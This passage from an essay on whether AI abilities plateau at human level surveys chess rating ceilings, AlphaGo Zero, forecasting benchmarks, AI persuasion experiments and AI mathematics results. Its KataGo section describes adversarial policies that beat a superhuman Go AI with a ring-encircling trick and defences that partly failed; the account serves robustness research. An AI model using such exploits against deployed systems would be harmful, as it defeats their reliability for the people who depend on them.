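Regan has made the most careful attempts to estimate the rating of perfect play. In his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a player "top-class" if it can score at least 25 percent against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. By the Elo formula, an opponent who scores 75 percent is about 190 points stronger, which Regan rounds to 200. He thinks it plausible that today's best engines are top-class, as long as they vary their moves slightly so that opponents can't prepare traps in advance. That would put perfect play no higher than the 3800s, and he treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range.

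The figure depends heavily on the 25 percent score, which is a guess. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, a 2016 forum discussion, Regan assumed only that an engine could score 10 percent, which allows a perfect player to be 366 points stronger. The figure also depends on the rating list, since 200 points above CCRL's blitz rating for Stockfish is just under 4000.

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel (2026), co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, makes a looser version of the argument and reaches a similar number. He thinks a player rated around 4000 could steer any game into a draw, so nobody could be rated higher, but he gives no calculation for that number. Stockfish's Fischer Random rating is already above 4000, although that list uses different starting positions and a different pool of results.

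Other estimates start from the quality of individual moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, by Regan and Haworth, rates players by comparing their moves with an engine's evaluations rather than by counting wins. Human players' average error falls steadily as their ratings rise, so Regan could extend the line to the rating at which the error would be zero. In the 2016 discussion he put this between 3200 and 3400, below the ratings some engines already had. A second line, for how often players choose the engine's top-ranked move, reaches 100 percent somewhere above 5000. Since good engines choose the same move only about 75 to 80 percent of the time, Regan thought it fairer to stop the line at that level, which still gave a rating above 4000.

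Both lines are extrapolated from human play, as judged by an analysis engine that Regan rates at only about 3100 to 3200. He warns that anything above 3100 needs other evidence. Another participant in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* extended the shrinking gains from each doubling of thinking time until they reached zero, and estimated perfect play at 4400 to 4800. In *Doubling of time control*, the forum member Kai Laskos expected doublings to stop helping one engine at 3700 to 3800, then withdrew some of his more general statements about how such quantities are related.

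These estimates differ by well over a thousand points, partly because "perfect play" is ambiguous. A player who never turns a draw into a loss is mathematically perfect, but might choose at random among drawing moves and let weak opponents escape with draws. A player who also sets the most difficult problems for each opponent would have a much higher rating. Some small games avoid this problem. In Hex, where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets MoHex's rating to zero and measures every other player down from there.

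### Checkers, where a machine reached the ceiling

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers on the standard board is a draw with perfect play. Their computers built tables giving the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until every line needed for the proof reached the tables. A program with access to this proof can't lose, and no future program can do better against a perfect opponent.

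The best human checkers player had already come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley dominated the game for four decades and lost only a handful of games. In 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In a rematch two years later, they drew all six games played before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. Checkers therefore has a ceiling near the human level, and machines passed the best human only narrowly. The ceiling in chess is hundreds of rating points above Carlsen. The same kinds of program, which look ahead and evaluate positions, gained a small advantage over humans in checkers and a huge one in chess, so the difference comes from the games themselves. A plateau in chess engines would likewise come from chess itself, and Howey would need other evidence to conclude that intelligence has a similar limit.

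Regan expects the ceiling in Go to be higher than in chess. Each player makes over a hundred moves, and a tiny difference can decide the result. Under the usual modern rules, Go also has no draws to protect the weaker player.

### AlphaGo and the limits of human games

Go also tests one of Ord's ceilings, the limit set by training data. If this limit holds, a program that learns from human games should stop near the level of the humans who played them.

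To build the first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in human games. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to decide which continuations to explore. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Starting from human games therefore did not limit the program to human strength, because self-play added something those games did not contain.

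*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and a network that chose moves at random. For each move, the network guided a search that usually found a better move than the network had suggested. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next searches better. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

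A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. DeepMind rated the two programs at 5,185 and 4,858 Elo, a difference that predicts a score of 0.87, close to the actual 0.89.

For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games alone. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day.

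AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that a ceiling set by human data can disappear when a program generates its own data. But in most fields, a program can't practice without limit and have its results scored automatically, as it can in Go. AlphaGo Zero's training was also a kind of self-amplifying process, since better play produced better training data. It took the program from random moves to far above human level in days, but it amplified only skill at Go. The program did not get better at designing learning programs, so the process did not extend beyond the game.

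### Handicaps and hidden weaknesses

One way to measure a machine's superiority is to let it start with fewer pieces, since even a perfect player loses from a lost position. In January 2016, the engine Komodo played four games with various handicaps against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players. Komodo drew the three games in which it gave up material and won the fourth, in which Nakamura got several free moves at the start. Komodo's advantage of several hundred Elo points was worth roughly a pawn.

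The handicap an engine can overcome also depends on how it treats its opponent. Stockfish plays as though the other side will find the best replies. This works poorly when it starts without its queen and needs human mistakes to win, and strong players beat it easily. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the engine Leela designed for such games, is weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess but wins most of its online games without its queen, even against strong players. It keeps the position complicated and waits for errors. A grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time should still win, and no improvement in the engine could entirely remove that limit.

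Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a more surprising weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs specifically to beat it, and these attackers won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attackers did not play good Go, and human amateurs could beat them. In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a huge number of stones.

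People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against.

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C, which *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* calls transitivity. These results break that assumption. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so a single rating can't describe all three relationships. The results also count against taking Regan's 25 percent for granted, because an engine's results against ordinary opponents may not show how it would do against its most difficult opponent. However, nobody has found a comparable weakness in the best chess engines.

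Repairs have only partly worked. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack. Tseng and colleagues, an overlapping group, tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly by varying the same surrounding trick. The programs had learned to block particular sequences without learning the general idea, which a human player can grasp after seeing it once or twice.

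KataGo is thus superhuman by the usual test, results against the best humans, yet it makes errors that a careful amateur would avoid. These errors hardly matter in a board game, but they would matter much more in a narrow system that controls something people have a reason to attack.

### What changed

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better decision. By this measure, professionals' decisions changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to try more moves that had not appeared in earlier games,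 and these new moves tended to be better.

The timing is consistent with players learning from the machines, but the study can't fully separate this from other changes in training. Memorising a program's openings would also raise the measure without deepening players' understanding. Even so, a lack of good examples, rather than the limits of the human brain, had evidently held Go professionals back.

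Superhuman engines changed little outside the games. Within them, engines became ordinary training tools and made cheating easy enough that chess organisers use statistical methods like Regan's to detect it. People still play and watch human championships. Another few hundred Elo points would not cure a disease or lower electricity bills, because neither depends on skill at chess or Go. The learning methods have been applied more widely, especially in fields such as mathematics where, as in games, a program can check whether an answer is right.

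## Forecasting and persuasion: skills in which humans were said to be near the limit

The ceiling in chess is far above the best humans, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that chess engines beat people by calculating faster, and that this speed hardly matters in most other work. They suspect that humans in many fields already perform close to the best possible level.

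They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, so they don't believe in a general ceiling. They claim that in these fields the limit comes from the world rather than from the forecaster. If they are right, this would strongly support premise 2 for these fields, because a better algorithm or a faster chip could not lift such a limit.

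### Uncertainty that no forecaster can remove

The essay's term for this limit is "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome depends partly on chance. Someone who knows a coin is fair still can't call more than half the tosses correctly in the long run. A close election might be decided by a storm on polling day, or by a remark the candidate has not yet thought of making.

How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can find out. A person who could measure a coin's spin as it left the thumb would correctly call far more than half the tosses. A forecast can go wrong through chance, missing information or poor use of the information available. A machine could beat people by gathering more information or using it better, so the prediction holds only if trained people already do both nearly as well as possible.

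The best-known test of such limits is the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). Narayanan was one of the paper's many co-authors. The challenge used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected through interviews, psychological tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, whether the household had been evicted or suffered material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off or taken part in job training.

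The organisers revealed the outcomes for half the families so that teams could train their models. They then scored each model on other families, whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than predicting the average, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. The best scores among 160 teams were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome being predicted, or a close proxy, measured at age nine.

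Teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. They made their worst errors on the same families, such as those who unexpectedly faced eviction. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information and better methods would not have helped much.

But facts missing from a dataset may still exist elsewhere. The data left out genetics and location and stopped six years before the outcomes. About 2,100 families is also a small sample when each has thousands of variables. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time gap. The challenge didn't include human forecasters, so it can't show that people are near the limit, but it does show that a ceiling on prediction can be so low that a very simple method comes close to it.

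### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80 percent chance of winning. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. If 80 percent is the right probability given everything anyone can know, the forecaster's average score on elections like this is

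0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If each event has an 80 percent chance of happening given what forecasters know, a forecaster who always said 80 percent would get an average Brier score of 0.16 (the score is the squared error, so lower is better). One who said 100 percent would average 0.20, and one who said 50 percent would average 0.25. The best possible average is 0.16, and only new information could lower it.

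The floor differs from one set of questions to another, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5 percent of the events in a contest happen, someone who says 5 percent every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. A formula from 1973, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits to Murphy, separates the parts:

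Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Reliability is a penalty for probabilities that don't match the actual frequencies, for example when events rated at 80 percent happen only 60 percent of the time. Resolution is the reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones. A careful forecaster can reduce the penalty to nearly zero, but the available information limits resolution. Nobody can measure that limit directly, so researchers can only see whether better forecasters keep appearing.

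### Machines against the best human forecasters

For several years the results supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The usual human standard is the superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects 2024 scores from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and members of the public scored 0.121. The best large language model scored 0.122, even when it could see a human crowd's forecast.

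On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people compete to forecast events, and that summer's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

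A forecasting cup is a weak test, though, because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and the questions cover only four months. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, now thinks AI is close to human performance, but in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* he still calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

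ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters more directly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites.

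Cassi's system slightly outscored the superforecasters on market questions in August 2026, by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index that ForecastBench now reports, according to a pseudonymous analyst in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always saying 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The one-point lead is a difference of about 0.005 in Brier score. Misjudging every probability by seven percentage points would worsen an otherwise perfect forecaster's Brier score by about as much.

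Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the claim of parity between AIs and superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Many of the "market questions" could be settled from sports or climate records, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment also suspects that the AIs are mostly copying market prices.

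Dominus found some support for this suspicion. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. The benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, so much of their apparent skill came from other people's bets. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one wrote that a market's figure looked about right.

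Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by asking its Pros, a group of top forecasters, to answer new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best AI forecasters scored −0.26 against a team of ten Pros, where zero means a tie. Earlier scores were −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. On this logarithmic scale, 20 points on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60 percent and giving it 49 percent, while 0.26 points is a fraction of one percentage point. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI.

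So the forecasting prediction has narrowly survived, because AI has caught up with trained human teams on these questions but has not clearly overtaken them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May of that year, still had the Pros ahead by a large margin. It quoted an extrapolation from ForecastBench that put parity in November 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity four months before then.

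Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* considers conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AIs on these about a year earlier. They did much worse than on ordinary questions, and experts still thought they were behind the best superforecasters in late 2026. AIs are also largely untested on questions about events several years ahead, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

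### Whether forecasts are near a floor

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation would predict the near-tie between AIs and Pros if both groups had reached the same floor. But a near-tie would also occur if one group were improving faster and was just passing the other.

The raw scores don't show whether the superforecasters were near the limit. They scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions from 2024 whose answers are known. That would be the best possible score if every event had a 9 percent or 91 percent chance of happening and nobody could know more. But if most of the answers were nearly certain and the superforecasters got a few of them badly wrong, a much better score was possible.

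Comparisons between forecasters are more informative. On the same 57 questions, market prices scored 0.100, so some of the markets' error was reducible, although 57 questions is a small sample. Dominus also compared prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions, and the later prices scored 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier ones. Ten days of news had removed some of the uncertainty. A forecaster who found the relevant facts sooner could gain part of that improvement early.

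Machines are well placed to find facts faster than people. De Neufville says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that one system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question. In forecasting, speed therefore provides more information, though the essay treated it as irrelevant to most tasks. The systems still fail to open some web pages, and De Neufville takes such easily fixed faults as a sign that they are not close to their ceiling. He expects other faults, such as applying probability incorrectly, to be harder to fix, though probably not impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute also says that AIs may become more accurate than superforecasters.

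Forecasting error must have a floor, as it does for weather, but little evidence suggests that the best humans have reached it. Stronger evidence would be AI scores that flatten just beyond the human level while the underlying models keep improving. Two seasons of near-parity are too few to show whether that is happening.

Cheap forecasts may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government or business could afford to ask thousands of questions that nobody would have paid a human team to answer. Its decisions might not improve, though, because it would still have to ask useful questions and act on the answers.

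### Persuasion against human experts

For persuasion, the supposed limit lies in the listener. People have their own interests and beliefs, which may limit how far any argument can move them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as the extra shift in agreement compared with that group. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AIs were leading commercial models from four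 companies, instructed to persuade by providing information.

The human opponents included ordinary online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

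| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the others combine all three. The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener, and look up what the AI would have written instead. They then used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

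When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true.

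This is a problem for the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*, because the human limitation that mattered in these conversations was speed, which the essay dismissed as irrelevant in most areas. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, since it stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could close some of the gap, and the essay's forecasting prediction explicitly allows people simple tools of this kind.

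More claims also bring diminishing returns. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling them from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of only about four points. If the pattern continued, the next four points would take more than a hundred claims in 15 minutes, and a reader could hardly absorb that many.

### Money, and what people will not do

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a little over three times as much.

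The AI clearly outperformed professionals, but it was far from able to persuade any person of any claim. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. About half were still unconvinced by the AI, even though a reasonable person could take either side on these questions and changing their minds had no consequences for them.

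The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

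*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The claim about persuasion is too strong. Their prediction concerns persuading people to act against their own interest, and their essay discounted an earlier test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, a test in which people give away part of £1 should be discounted too. A proper test would compare AI with skilled con artists at getting people to hand over their savings or a password, which would be hard to do ethically.

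The broader idea that trained humans are already near the limit of persuasion looks wrong, at least in text. Narayanan and Kapoor did say they were unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. Slow typing might be another. But an AI without such a limitation still outperforms the people who have it, and anyone running a text campaign can use that advantage today.

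How much AI persuasion matters outside the laboratory depends on how many people it reaches. The people in these experiments were paid to take part, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. In ordinary media, messages tend to differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. But an AI can hold millions of conversations at once, and many people already talk to one every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the small effect that remains after several months.

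## Mathematics: whether progress slowed at the human level

The supposed limits on forecasting and persuasion lie in the world or the listener. A ceiling near the human level could also come from training data, since most AI systems learn mainly from what people have written. Mathematics is a good place to look for such a ceiling because language models learned the subject largely from human textbooks and papers, and a proof that no mathematician has found would fairly clearly go beyond them.

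### The imitation argument

A language model learns by predicting the next word of human text, so it learns to write what a person would have written. Taken literally, this means that a perfect model of competent mathematicians would be as competent as they are and make the same kinds of mistakes, and that more data would only help a model imitate them more accurately.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the argument a precise form. Suppose the training data come from k experts, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that fits the data perfectly reproduces their average:

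f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Its expected score on any test is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

But engineers don't have to use the model's answers in the proportions it learned. Suppose ten weak chess players face the same position. Six find the right move, and the other four each make a different blunder. A model that imitates them exactly plays the right move 60 percent of the time. If an engineer lowers the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the model's most likely answers, the model plays the right move almost every time. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the training data.

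Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. Each played 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. With the temperature close to zero, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above every player they had learned from, but the third did not get past 1500.

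The third model's failure fits the explanation. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from player to player, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on less varied data did not surpass their teachers. Voting can't correct a mistake that most players share, or find a move that hardly any of them would consider. So averaging can make a model better than its teachers, but probably not by much.

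The same study proves that a model can also combine different kinds of expertise. If each expert is reliable in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, the right answer gets the most votes in every area, and the model outperforms every one of the experts. This could help a lot in mathematics, where few people know more than a couple of specialities well. But it still requires someone in the data to know the answer, which nobody does for an open problem.

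### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

AlphaGo Zero used self-play to avoid being limited by human games, and verifiable rewards offer language models a similar option. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Because the program provides the training signal, human skill no longer sets an obvious limit.

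*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) casts doubt on this. It compares language models before and after such training, and reports that the trained models' reasoning already lay within the range of the base models. The range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank as training went on. Six popular training methods gave similar results. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. We would expect this because if the base model never solves a problem, no attempt earns a reward, and training has nothing to reinforce.

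The study did find that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning. But distillation needs a stronger model, so it can't explain how the strongest model improves.

In long arguments, a new ability is hard to distinguish from a more reliable old one. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It would find the whole proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to nine in ten, it finds the whole proof about 12 percent of the time, even though it could already do each step occasionally before the training.

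The order of training may matter for the same reason. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable planned sequence of training problems can take a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. The dispute isn't settled, but the question of a ceiling depends more on what the strongest models have solved than on which part of their training made that possible.

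### Exams with known answers

In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, were too hard for AI to solve in real time. He doubted that anyone could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. The next month, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal (The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold that year below 20 percent.

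Olympiad problems are for gifted teenagers, while FrontierMath, built by the research group Epoch AI, tests professional mathematics. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains problems that can take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then scored 13 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and its successor GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, QbitAI reported 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

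The last score comes from a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original problems were faulty. If every fault had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old set, and AI scores would have levelled off there even if AI had kept improving.

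OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old set, along with their solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch withheld. With so few problems, the difference may be due to chance.

Tier 4 covers most major branches of mathematics, and few if any people could do well across all of it. But the people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so such an exam can show that a machine has reached their level, not that it has surpassed them.

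### Open problems on a fixed budget

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Tao objected that companies announce such successes without saying how often the model failed, what the attempts cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

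*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that meets most of these objections. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the 68 open conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. He judged that a human who settled any of them would have a paper worthy of a high-level journal. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

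GPT-6 Astra settled two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models settled none. Astra raised its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000.

One of the five is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Bloom dates it to 1931, when Erdős was 18. The problem concerns sets of numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any given fraction, there is a set whose largest member is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

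Astra settled two of the conjectures on every attempt, ten attempts in total. It never settled 63 of them, including 56 on which it completed a total of 172 attempts. So most of the list was beyond this model at budgets close to these. But Astra settled two others in only one of three attempts each, which suggests that some conjectures were near the limit of what it could do, and it would probably settle a few more with larger budgets.

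The machine scored 3 percent on a list of problems where mathematicians had scored zero, in many cases after decades of work. This comparison overstates the machine's relative ability, because the list excludes every problem that people have solved. However, requiring proofs in Lean can lower the machine's score, since a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it.

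The First Proof test avoids the bias in the list by using questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, Howlett concluded from the first round that AI was not about to replace mathematicians (*First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, for seven of the ten problems, expert referees passed at least one AI solution.

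### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

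The claimed results include several that specialists had sought for most of their careers. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Under this conjecture, computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems unless they can also efficiently solve a vast class of problems that experts believe to be intractable. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of part of the release (2026), also lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. If that proof is right, it settles a conjecture on Bloom's list that Astra had failed to settle, so Astra's 3 percent was not a ceiling.

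Some of Tao's objections still apply. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model did not solve.

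Checking has been quick where computers can do it, but slow when it depends on people. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet.

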